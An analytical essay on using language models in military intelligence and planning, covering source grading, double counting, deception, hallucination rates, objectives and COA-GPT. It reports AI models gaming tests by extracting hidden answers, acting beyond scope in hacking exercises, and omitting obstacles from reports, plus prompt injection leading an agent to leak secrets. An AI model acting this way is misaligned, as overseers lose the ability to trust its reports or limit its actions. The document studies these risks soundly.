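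The case still matters, because the user needed no spies and no secret network. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts' time has protected people and facilities more than secrecy has. If that is right, cheap analysis removes protection from things that were never secret. Closing accounts is only a partial remedy, because people can use downloadable models instead. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, estimated where Twitter users live, it was typically off by 26 kilometres, not much worse than the best closed model. The battalion should assume that the armed group can also search the town's posts about the battalion's platoons.

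### What a smooth summary can lose

Intelligence services have ways of recording uncertainty. NATO's system gives each report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability can't be judged. The number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth can't be judged. A plausible story from a shepherd whom no patrol has met before might be rated F3. The two grades are separate because a report can be true or false whatever the source's record.

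American analysts also follow two directives from the head of the intelligence community. Directive 203 ties words to probabilities. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55, "likely" means 55 to 80 and "very likely" means 80 to 95. It uses "confidence" to mean how good the evidence and reasoning are, and tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can think an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one shepherd's report. Directive 206 requires finished reports to cite their sources and describe their strengths and weaknesses.

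A model can drop all of these qualifications in one sentence, turning "An untested source says that mortars may have moved to the clearing on Sunday" into "Mortars are in the clearing." People do this too. Anthropic attributed the naval case to an "Iran-nexus threat actor", which leaves open how closely the user was tied to the government, but the headline *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) named Iran itself as the user.

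An officer should be suspicious of a paragraph that makes unqualified claims but cites only reports graded F3. The practical remedy is to store each report's grade as a field and have ordinary software print it beside every sentence that cites the report, so the reader sees the grade however the model words the sentence. A confidence figure from the model, such as 90 per cent, is no substitute for the grade, because the model produces that figure by prediction too.

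Analysis done with a model can still include graded sources and judgements if the user insists on them. Anthropic found a China-based user who ran a three-person team of defence writers and had Claude help investigate a foreign microwave weapon. The team ranked its public sources by credibility and attached probabilities to its guesses about who supplied one component. Anthropic took this as a sign of professional training but did not say whether the guesses were right, so the case does not show that such analysis is accurate.

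### Two reports from one shepherd

The easiest mistake to make in a combined system is to count the same information twice. Suppose the staff starts with a 20 per cent belief that the mortars are in the clearing, or odds of 1 to 4. The patrol then reports that a local man saw them there. The staff thinks such a report is four times as likely if the mortars are there as if they are not, so it multiplies the odds by four, which gives 4 to 4, or 50 per cent.

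An hour later the town's police also report mortars in the clearing. If the police have their own witness, the odds rise fourfold again, to 16 to 4, or 80 per cent. But if they talked to the same shepherd, their report adds nothing and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Under Directive 203, 50 per cent is a "roughly even chance" and 80 per cent is on the border of "very likely". A commander might only send a drone at 50 per cent but move a platoon at 80.

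The system makes this mistake easier because it collects more copies. The shepherd's nephew posts the story online, and a news site repeats it. The model's summary from Tuesday is saved to the shared store, and on Wednesday the system retrieves it as another document about mortars. Counting that summary as a third independent report would raise the odds to 64 to 4, or about 94 per cent, even though nobody had seen anything new.

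The Iran-linked case is also an example here. A search finds Anthropic's report and Ceder's article in Military Times, published a day later. The article relies on the report for its account of the case, so the two count as one source.

To notice double counting, a reader has to trace each report back to the original observer. Unusual details can help: if the patrol and the police both describe a blue truck with a missing door, they may well have the same witness. A system could record the original observer as part of the provenance and count observers instead of documents. Software that finds near-identical texts is reliable for copied reports but much less so for a story that three people have retold in their own words. Independence is also a matter of degree. Two shepherds who discussed the truck over dinner provide more evidence than one witness but less than two independent witnesses,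 so the estimate should be somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent.

### Old records, decoys and planted text

A report that was accurate when written may be out of date by the time someone uses it. Mortars seen on Sunday may be gone by Thursday, and an engineer's assessment of a bridge may predate a flood. Outdated records became a public issue in the 2026 war with Iran after a strike on a school in Minab. They are hard to spot because the date on a record may be the date of its last edit. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a village's name on Thursday, the record of the mortars there shows "updated Thursday", although nobody has checked the site since Sunday. Readers therefore need the date of the last observation. The system can also set a time limit for each kind of fact, perhaps hours for mortar positions and years for terrain, and flag records that have passed it.

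Deception is harder to handle, since the enemy wants the report to look convincing. The group could leave drainpipes under camouflage nets, or pay the shepherd to report mortars. Even the possibility of deception makes the report weaker evidence. Suppose an honest report would arrive 80 per cent of the time if the mortars were there and 20 per cent of the time if they were not, which gives the factor of four. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the group would plant the report when the clearing has no mortars, the chance of getting the report in that case rises from 20 to about 47 per cent. The factor falls from four to about 1.7, and after one report the staff's belief that the mortars are there is 30 per cent instead of 50.

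Public sources are the easiest for an enemy to fill with false material. Recorded Future (2026), a company that sells threat intelligence, reports that Iran's influence operations include inflated claims of military effectiveness and automated posting through fake accounts. Evidence may be planted if all of it comes through channels the enemy can reach. The usual remedy is to look for a source that is hard to fool in the same way. For example, drainpipes look like mortars from above, but observers on the ground would see no scorched grass around them and nobody carrying ammunition to them.

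A language model may misjudge how far to trust such files. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) reviews an earlier test in which models answered questions from documents that contradicted one another, lacked the answer or conflicted with common knowledge. The models often answered confidently even when the documents didn't contain the answer. When a document conflicted with common knowledge, they tended to rely on common knowledge. This tendency protects against some crude lies, but it is a problem in intelligence work because surprising reports are sometimes true.

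Planted text, a technique specialists call prompt injection, is a newer kind of deception aimed at the model itself. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between them. Somebody could hide an instruction in a public web page for any model to leave out reports about the hills, and a model summarising the page might follow it. Caballero and Jenkins point out that prompt injection matters much more once a model has access to classified information. In the worst case, an agent could follow a planted instruction to fetch a secret document and send it somewhere.

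An officer might notice that an answer changes sharply after one public document is added to the file, or that none of the cited passages supports a recommendation. The officer can easily ask again without the public documents and compare the answers. Developers have tested filters and special training against planted text. These stop many known attacks, but attackers who study a defence have often found a way round it. Limiting what the model can do is safer. A model that reads outside web pages should not be able to open secret files or send messages, so that a successful attack can do no more than produce a bad summary.

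### Invented facts

The system can also go wrong when nobody is attacking it and every report is up to date, because models sometimes make things up. The most quoted figures come from HalluLens (April 2025), in which Bang and colleagues gave 13 models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models had presumably seen in training. When the models answered, they were wrong between 27 and 85 per cent of the time, with GPT-4o wrong 45 per cent of the time. Bang and colleagues also asked about animals, medicines, shops and events that don't exist, and the models treated these as real in 2 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question.

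Kane and Chaudhry cited these numbers in August 2026 as the error rates of "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. That is misleading because all 13 models date from 2024, and the worst scores belong to Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which were small even then. The mistake illustrates the problem, since the citation is real and the numbers are nearly exact, but the source does not support describing the models as frontier.

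The questions also tested memory, while a staff would mostly ask about documents given to the model, which is easier. Bang and colleagues also report a test of summarising news articles, in which GPT-4o added to or contradicted the article in 1.5 per cent of summaries at the end of 2024.

The newer results are mixed. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations of several turns about law, medicine, research and programming, starting from 950 deliberately difficult questions and telling the models to cite their sources. Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, made unsupported claims about 60 per cent of the time without web search and about 30 per cent with it. Errors grew more common in later turns because the models built on their earlier mistakes. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models, several of them cheaper versions, invented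 names of software packages in 3.6 to 5 per cent of mentions. The best did about as well as the best model of 2024. Neither study used military documents or covers Opus 5, which Anthropic has since released. Error rates are probably near the low end of all these figures for a summary of one patrol report, and higher for an hour of back-and-forth about the enemy's supply lines.

Search is the best-tested remedy, and it halved the errors in HalluHard. Letting a model decline to answer also helps, but in HalluLens the largest Llama 3.1 model, which had the lowest error rate, refused 57 per cent of the questions that it should have been able to answer. GPT-4o refused 4 per cent, so it gave more wrong answers and also more right ones. A staff might prefer the model that refuses more often when it needs the range of a mortar, and the one that answers more often when it needs a list of places to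 search.

Checking citations also works, but only if somebody reads the cited sources, because Fan and colleagues found that models often cite a real and suitable source for a detail it doesn't contain. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims against research papers. An automatic checker was much quicker and agreed with them on 88 per cent of the judgements about content, compared with 93 per cent agreement between the two postgraduates. A headquarters could run such a program on the whole summary and reserve its officers for the few claims that the plan depends on, starting with the range of the mortars and the date they were last seen.

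## Stating the objective, and what goes wrong when a model reasons from it

Once the battalion finds the mortars, it could destroy them, drive them out of range or persuade the armed group not to fire. The brigade's order helps it choose, because the order requires the bridge to stay open. Higher headquarters often start from much vaguer instructions, such as "deter an attack".

### From a purpose to something a model can plan towards

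Suppose a government fears that a neighbouring state will fire missiles at its main port, and orders a headquarters to deter the attack. Neither officers nor a model can plan from that order alone, because it leaves open what to do, what to avoid and how to tell whether the plan is working. The staff has to add four things.

The end state might be that the neighbour's ten missile launchers are back in their barracks by December and merchant ships are still using the port. One constraint might be a ban on flying within 20 kilometres of the border. Priorities determine which aim gives way when two conflict. If avoiding a war ranks above watching the launchers, the staff will accept a gap in surveillance when closing it would require a provocative flight.

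Measures of effectiveness indicate whether the operation is achieving its purpose. The staff could track how many launchers are outside their barracks, or what insurers charge ships to enter the port. The number of patrols flown measures only the work done, since patrols could double while the launchers move closer.

Deterrence is hard to measure because success means that no attack comes. The patrols may have prevented an attack, or the neighbour may never have planned one. If launchers return to barracks, it may be because an exercise has ended rather than because of the patrols. The staff therefore needs several measures that would change for different reasons, and it should write down in advance which results would persuade it that the plan is failing.

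A language model can read the purpose, the end state and the priorities as ordinary text. It can also help write them, for example by listing what "deter" might cover. The measures have to be numbers that a simulation can estimate for each plan. Constraints are safest when ordinary software enforces them, for example by rejecting any route inside the 20-kilometre line, because a model may overlook a rule it has only in prose.

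Objective-driven reasoning means working backwards from a stated goal to the actions that would best achieve it. For the neighbour to withdraw its launchers, its leaders must expect an attack to fail. They will expect that if the port can shoot down most of the missiles, and that requires a second air-defence battery, which must sail by Monday. Each of these steps is an assumption. An officer who knows the neighbour might object that its leaders would think the new battery was there to prepare an attack on them. The staff can then debate that step and perhaps look for evidence on it, which is much harder to do with a general's intuition.

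A stated goal also lets the staff judge many options by the same standard. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, notes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that a human staff usually has time for two or three courses of action. His main example, COA-GPT, is an experimental language-model planner from the US Army's research laboratory that can produce dozens of options from the same starting position.

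### Sixty sorties

Suppose deterrence fails and the government decides to strike. The headquarters has 60 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The ten launchers move and hide, so each takes five sorties to destroy. The neighbour also has 90 military warehouses, which take one sortie each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every attack succeeds.

| Instruction to the planning software | Launchers | Warehouses | Targets hit |
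|---|---|---|---|
| Hit as many targets as possible | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Destroy as many launchers as possible, then use up the sorties | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Destroy at least six launchers, then hit as many targets as possible | 6 | 30 | 36 |

If the plan includes L launchers, 60 − 5L sorties remain for warehouses, and the total number of targets is L + (60 − 5L), or 60 − 4L. Each launcher therefore reduces the total by four. Software that maximises targets will leave all ten launchers alone, which is what the staff asked for but leaves the port as exposed as before. Software that maximises launchers destroyed gets all ten with 50 sorties. It hits ten warehouses as well only because the instruction says to use up the remaining sorties, since warehouses don't add to the launcher count. A briefing slide that shows only totals would make this plan look worse, with 20 targets against 60 for the plan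 that does nothing to protect the port.

The staff could instead give launchers a weight. Five sorties are enough for either one launcher or five warehouses, so the software will choose launchers only if the staff values one at more than five warehouses. Raising the weight from 4.9 to 5.1 changes the plan from no launchers to all ten, and nobody knows a launcher's value that precisely. Setting a minimum number of launchers, as in the last row of the table, avoids this jump, although someone still has to choose the figure of six.

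Even the count of launchers is a proxy for the government's aim, which is to stop missiles from landing on the port. If the neighbour keeps all its missiles in eight of the warehouses, eight sorties might achieve more than fifty. A program that receives only the two counts cannot detect this. A language model that also receives the purpose in words might generate a question about where the missiles are, which is a good reason to give it the purpose as well as the score.

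### The argument against relying on the score

The case against objective-driven planning rests on several premises. War aims are vague and disputed, and they change during a war. Any measurable substitute for them omits something. A strong optimiser, meaning a program that searches a great many plans for the highest score, will exploit whatever the score omits. If these premises are all true, the top-scoring plan may be a bad one, and improving the search makes the problem worse.

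Governments are often vague on purpose. Allies can agree to "deter an attack" because the phrase leaves open what each of them would risk. Putting a number on a launcher forces a choice that the ministers avoided, and may leave that choice to whoever configures the software. The best reply to this objection is that somebody has to decide where the aircraft go anyway, and a written weight at least makes the choice visible. Planners can also use the software to check whether a disagreement changes the plan. If one minister thinks a launcher is worth six warehouses and another thinks twelve, both values produce the same plan. Values of three and eight produce opposite plans, so the headquarters should send the question back to the ministers. This answers most of the objection, provided the headquarters does send it back instead of averaging the two values.

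Halfway through the war, the government may decide that it wants talks more than it wants the launchers destroyed. A model can redo the plan in minutes, where a staff might need days, but somebody has to tell it that the aim has changed. The old aim can survive in saved instructions, target lists and weights that nobody remembers to edit, and the system will go on producing good plans for that aim.

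Changing one part of a plan can also make a model drop instructions that should still apply. TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT’s GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change* describes a reviewer who had the model plan a week of dinners, then altered one of them without repeating the original rules. The model changed that meal and kept the rest of the plan intact. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-6.2 succeeds at following instructions on particularly hard prompts 78.1 per cent of the time, up from 62.5 per cent for GPT-6. It still fails on more than one in five of those prompts, which would be alarming if the forgotten instruction were the 20-kilometre line.

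Sometimes planning changes the aim. A government that learns that the launchers would take 50 of its 60 sorties may decide to settle for less. Software that treats the goal as fixed will report the best way to reach it without suggesting that the goal requires too much. The staff can avoid this by asking what each of several goals would require, instead of asking for the best plan for one.

The Vietnam War is the standard example of a stand-in for the objective that omitted too much. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had brought quantitative management methods from the Ford Motor Company to the Pentagon. Holding ground meant little in Vietnam, so the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. According to Gallitelli, units exaggerated the enemy's losses and played down their own to please their superiors. Even an honest count would not have measured the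 Viet Cong's determination to continue.

The best reply to the premise is that no language model was involved. Human staffs have always planned by measures that leave things out, so the objection applies to bad measures, whoever or whatever uses them. Without measures, commanders would have to rely on anecdotes. Gallitelli, who is mostly critical of automated planning, still calls metrics indispensable for deciding how large a force a task needs. He also cites Christopher Lawrence, who drew on a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 and stressed that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates are useful in determining how battles turn out. Gallitelli himself would use such figures for planning but not to predict who will win.

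However, his account includes a finding that weakens the reply. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Some of the others may have come to doubt it only in hindsight. But if many distrusted the count at the time and it stayed in use anyway, having an experienced person look at the number is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Those who distrusted it also had to report upwards in the only terms their superiors asked for. Critics made a similar complaint about strike counts in the 2026 war with Iran.

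COA-GPT's score has similar gaps. It adds ten points for destroying enemy forces or seizing important ground, subtracts ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats, and counts the casualties on each side. Gallitelli points out that it leaves out the will of the population, the enemy's morale and what happens after the battle. If the staff looks mainly at enemy losses, a plan that avoids heavy fighting by going round the enemy can look worse than a head-on attack. COA-GPT is a laboratory prototype that its developers tested in a version of the video game StarCraft II, so its score is weak evidence of what an army would put into service. Developers could easily add a penalty for civilian deaths, but somebody would then have to set the number of deaths that destroying a launcher would justify. It is probably better to leave that decision to a commander advised by a lawyer than to build it into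 the score.

People exploit gaps in a measure too, as the inflated body counts show. A model has no promotion to gain from a high number, but it is more likely to find a gap because it can try many more plans, which is also one of its main attractions. Suppose the simulation's map wrongly shows a shallow ford near the flooded town, and one plan in 500 sends trucks through it and gets the top score. A staff that compares three plans has a 0.6 per cent chance of including such a plan. A system that tries 1,000 has a chance of about 86 per cent, and if it includes one, it will recommend it and the trucks will be lost.

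Correcting the map is an obvious and reasonable response. A strange plan at the top of the list may even be the easiest way to find the error, if somebody asks why it scored so well. The staff can also rerun the best plans with one assumption changed at a time and distrust any plan whose score drops sharply when a single ford closes. They can ask for five good plans that differ from one another instead of only the highest-scoring one. These checks use up some of the time the system was meant to save officers, and they find only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for.

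The argument is strong against letting a score choose the plan, but much weaker against writing down the objective and using the score to find where the options differ. A staff that refused to write down its objective would still have an objective and weights, but nobody could inspect them.

### Could a model be trusted to depart from its orders?

Armies have long used mission command to deal with objectives that turn out to be badly stated. A commander gives subordinates the purpose as well as the task, and they may depart from the order when following it would no longer serve the purpose. A lieutenant who finds the bridge collapsed, for example, may look for a ford. This depends on the commander making the intent clear and on the lieutenant knowing which departures the commander would accept.

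Suppose an officer tells a planning agent to schedule forty trucks across a bridge, and the agent retrieves a report that the bridge is down. It could follow the instruction literally and produce an unusable timetable. It could plan a crossing at the ford instead and state the change at the top of its answer. Or it could find that a neighbouring brigade has a mobile bridge, log into that brigade's supply system and order the bridge. The officer would want the second option. The third would also get the trucks across, but it would take equipment that another commander may need more.

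COA-GPT gives each unit one order at the start of the simulation and cannot revise it. Gallitelli says this is why it loses more friendly units than methods that keep updating their commands. He suggests letting it replan during the operation, or giving it rules in advance for likely surprises. Advance rules are the more cautious choice because a commander can read and approve them, but they don't cover the unpredicted surprises that mission command is meant to handle.

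AI companies now want something close to mission command from their general-purpose models. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that the new version asks models to work out what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model should check with the user when it expects the user might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully behave this way.

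Whether a headquarters should want an agent to depart from its literal instructions depends on what the agent is allowed to do. While it is only drafting plans, a departure does little harm, because an officer can reject the ford, and an agent that stopped at every missing map would save no time. Departures are riskier once the agent can send orders, book equipment or query other people's systems. A commander gives a lieutenant more freedom after watching how that lieutenant behaves, and one lieutenant's misjudgement usually affects one platoon. But many headquarters may run copies of the same model, which could misread the same kind of order in the same way at the same time.

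A sensible rule would let the agent vary the method and propose changes to the task, but leave the objective, the constraints and its own permissions to people. The software around the model would have to enforce the permissions, because recent tests suggest that writing "do not exceed your authority" in the instructions may not be enough.

### What coding and security tests suggest

In June, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI models can do, tried to run its standard set of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The group detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

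METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR regards neither figure as reliable. A headquarters would have the same problem if it ranked plans by a simulated score without checking how each plan got its score.

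MIRI's September 2026 review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that AI agents often cheat on the automated tests that check their work. Sometimes they do so against explicit instructions that they mention in their own written reasoning.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Armies face a similar problem when they try to encourage initiative without encouraging recklessness.

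These findings carry over to staff work only in part. METR's set consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Programs mark such tasks, so a model can exploit the marking system. Most staff work has no such system. An officer reads a summary of patrol reports, for example, and a model may fool the officer but has no hidden answer file to find. Staff work is more like METR's tasks when a simulation scores the plans, as in the overnight runs that Scale AI promises for Thunderforge. METR also warns that the wording of the task and the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the rate it measured would not apply to a headquarters even if the tasks were alike.

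Security tests provide even less direct evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, through simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, on the ground that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The testers had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

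The same two models ranked in the opposite order on ordinary programming work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was judging its own product, but both results can be true. They suggest that a model's conduct in one kind of work is a poor guide to its conduct in another, so a commander cannot use either result to estimate how often a planning agent would overstep. The tests do establish that capable models sometimes overstep after reading a clear limit. In a headquarters, an agent that lacks fuel figures might take them from an ally's database that it has no permission to open.

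Misleading reports of completed work are probably the problem most likely to carry over to military planning, because almost every staff task ends in a report. After the cancelled release, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In an assessment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated the model about level with GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In the port example, the agent might report that the second air-defence battery sails on Monday and omit that it found no ship free to carry it. An officer could catch this by asking which ship will carry the battery, or by comparing the report with a log of the agent's searches, if the system keeps one.

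## Recommending where forces should go

Once the objective is written down, the staff has to decide where each unit goes. The clearest public record of a language model attempting this comes from COA-GPT, the US Army research laboratory's experimental planner. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the prompt, so a reader can trace a recommendation from the commander's words to each unit's order. The system ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, and later designs use other software for much of its work.

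### From a prompt to sixteen orders

The test scenario is an attack across a river with four bridges. The friendly force has 16 units, mostly tanks, with some infantry in vehicles, two aviation units, a mortar and a scout. It has to cross from west to east, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map.

The prompt opens with standing instructions that describe the model's role as a commander's assistant and require it to give every friendly unit one of two commands. A unit can either move to a coordinate, fighting whatever it meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. A few sentences of doctrine list forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack. The prompt then describes the mission and terrain in plain English, with coordinates for the bridges, and lists the identification number, type, side and position of each of the 33 units. In some runs the model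 also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it.

The model replies in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other programs can read. Each course of action has a name, a command for every unit and an explanation of why it meets criteria from the Army's handbook, such as feasibility. Ordinary software draws the commands as arrows on a map and translates them into instructions for the simulation.

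The sample plan in the prompt mistakenly uses a command that isn't one of the two allowed and puts an infantry unit's number in an order for an aviation unit. The model seems to have handled these errors, since its plans ran. But an officer would struggle to spot a misplaced ten-digit number, so a program should check every order against the list of units before anyone reads the plan.

The commander revises a plan by typing comments, and the model writes a new version. Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments on every plan to keep the comparison fair. In the first, they told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, they told it to have only the scout take one of the bridges, and to split the remaining non-aviation units into two groups to advance on the enemy's two artillery units.

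Together, these comments specify tasks for all 16 units, leaving the model little to do beyond sorting 13 of them into two groups. The revised plans show that a commander can usefully redirect a whole force with two sentences, but they are poor evidence that the model could determine where the force should go.

### The StarCraft II results

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II. They had each version of COA-GPT write five plans and ran each plan ten times, for a total of 50 runs per version. Because the game is mostly deterministic, repeating a plan adds little information, so the effective sample size for each version is closer to five than to 50.

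They compared the scores with those of programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts itself to earn more points. The strongest of these started from one human demonstration and practised in 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT had no practice on the map and wrote its plans in seconds. Given only text and no comments, it still had a higher average score than every trained program. The version that was also given the satellite image matched the trained programs at first and beat them only after it received comments.

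A human expert played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. The best version of COA-GPT, after comments, scored 3.4 per cent less than the expert on average. That is a good result given that the expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units had to keep their initial orders. But the expert also lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The total score may understate COA-GPT's heavier losses because it also includes points for crossing bridges.

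The enemy was easy to plan against. The game's built-in program sent the defenders to fixed positions at three crossings, where they fired at anything in range, and the enemy's aviation flew a fixed patrol. A plan that beats defenders who never leave their posts could fail against a commander who moves a reserve. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy as future work. Their test showed that a general-purpose model could turn a description of a battlefield into orders that a simulation would accept and that performed well under its rules, a new result in early 2024.

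### What came after

British researchers took up the idea with newer models. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected three OpenAI models to a simulation of a guarded site. One model, o1, took about two minutes to write an overall plan. A faster model used that plan to choose the next step whenever the situation changed, such as sending the guard to a trespasser. A third model answered questions.

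Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected the site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed team and an emergency vehicle. Each worked with and without the assistant, in a quiet scenario with five threats and a busy one with fourteen. The assistant's suggestions were credible, but participants dealt with the threats no better or faster with them than without. They rarely used the assistant and found it distracting, especially when busy. It also sometimes failed to follow rules in its prompt.

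Ten civilians are a poor substitute for a trained staff, and the task may have been too simple for advice to help much. The study still points to a problem that COA-GPT's test could not detect, because its orders went straight into StarCraft II. A recommendation to a person helps only if the person has time to read it.

In the South Korean architecture that Park and colleagues propose, the language model has a much smaller part. It extracts the tasks, purpose and constraints from the higher headquarters' order. Image-recognition programs process photographs and video, and mapping software overlays roads, rivers, slopes and weather. Another model then estimates where the enemy's undetected units are by applying the enemy's doctrine to the terrain. If that doctrine puts artillery behind high ground, for example, the model places the undetected artillery behind the hills. The map shows observed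 units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. Finally, a simulation runs each friendly option against the most likely enemy plan and compares the options by chance of success and expected losses.

The dashed lines are a good idea because they keep the commander from mistaking a guess for a fact. Other parts of the design are less convincing. Nine platoons and ten possible positions allow a billion assignments, even ignoring timing, so Park and colleagues are probably too optimistic in thinking that current technology can generate all possible courses of action for a battalion. Testing only against the most likely enemy plan is also risky, since the enemy may choose a less likely one once it sees how the battalion has deployed. The paper reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that the parts work together.

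### Three units, three crossings

The design follows the now usual division of labour. The language model turns words into a well-defined problem. A solver (a program that searches for the best answer to such a problem), route planners and simulations do the calculations. The language model then explains the result.

Suppose a commander has three units to guard three river crossings. The intelligence officer expects an attack on one crossing, with probability 0.6 for the north, 0.3 for the middle and 0.1 for the south. Simulations suggest an attack breaks through with probability 0.9 if the crossing is unguarded, 0.5 against one unit, 0.2 against two and 0.1 against all three.

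These facts might be scattered over an order, an intelligence summary and a table. The language model has to collect them, identify the aim of making a breakthrough as unlikely as possible, and write the problem in a form that the solver accepts. For each placement, the solver multiplies the chance of an attack at each crossing by the chance that it succeeds, and adds the results. With two units in the north, one in the middle and none in the south, the risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

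| Units at north, middle and south | Risk if the forecast is right | Risk if the enemy attacks the weakest crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1-0 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 3-0-0 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 2-0-1 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 1-2-0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 1-1-1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The five other possible placements are all worse than an even spread, even if the forecast is right, so the solver will recommend 2-1-0.

That recommendation assumes that the enemy chooses where to attack without knowing where the units are. If a drone finds the south crossing empty, the enemy can attack there and succeed nine times out of ten. The even spread is riskier under the forecast but leaves no crossing empty. The better choice depends on the probability q that the enemy sees the placement. The risk of 2-1-0 is 0.36 + 0.54q, while the risk of the even spread stays at 0.50. The two are equal when q is about 0.26, so the commander should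 spread the units evenly if q is higher than that.

The solver cannot supply q, and it accounts for the enemy's drones only if somebody includes them. This is the main weakness of dividing the work between a language model and a solver. If the model omits one sentence about drones, the solver will solve the wrong problem perfectly, and the officer will receive an exact number with a fluent explanation. To guard against this, the model could list the figures and assumptions it took from the documents, each with its source. An officer could approve the list before the solver runs, since ten lines are much easier to check than a finished plan.

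The figures can also be wrong. If two units let through 40 per cent of attacks instead of 20, the risk of 2-1-0 rises from 0.36 to 0.48, and the plan loses most of its advantage over the even spread. The staff should therefore have the solver repeat the calculation with worse values, as they would for any high-scoring plan.

A good current model could do this small sum without a solver. But on larger problems, a solver helps because it can rule out whole groups of placements without examining each one, and for many kinds of problem it can prove that no better placement exists. A model that predicts an answer may produce a good placement, but it cannot prove that the placement is the best. A route planner also has to establish whether the second unit can reach the north crossing before dawn. If the unit can't, the placement should be excluded from the solver's options.

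### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has compared planning tools with trained crews in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote tools that crews tried in a simulated battle. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes the task as matching weapons to targets. This task is narrower than positioning forces, because the target is already known and the tool only ranks the aircraft, ships and missile batteries that could destroy it.

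Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the Air Force's AI tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while crews produced three in about 16 minutes. However, some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of this kind of mistake, in which a tool chooses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A person who doesn't know how the weapon finds its target could easily approve that plan.

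The published figures are hard to reconcile. Ten options in eight seconds is about 400 times the crews' rate, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, spoke of recommendations 16 times faster and 30 times more numerous. These figures may measure different things. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people. This is consistent with the general's complaint if the crews also made many unworkable plans.

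Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund estimated that a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be faulty. No officer will read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so the useful figure would be how often the top few are sound, but none of the accounts includes it.

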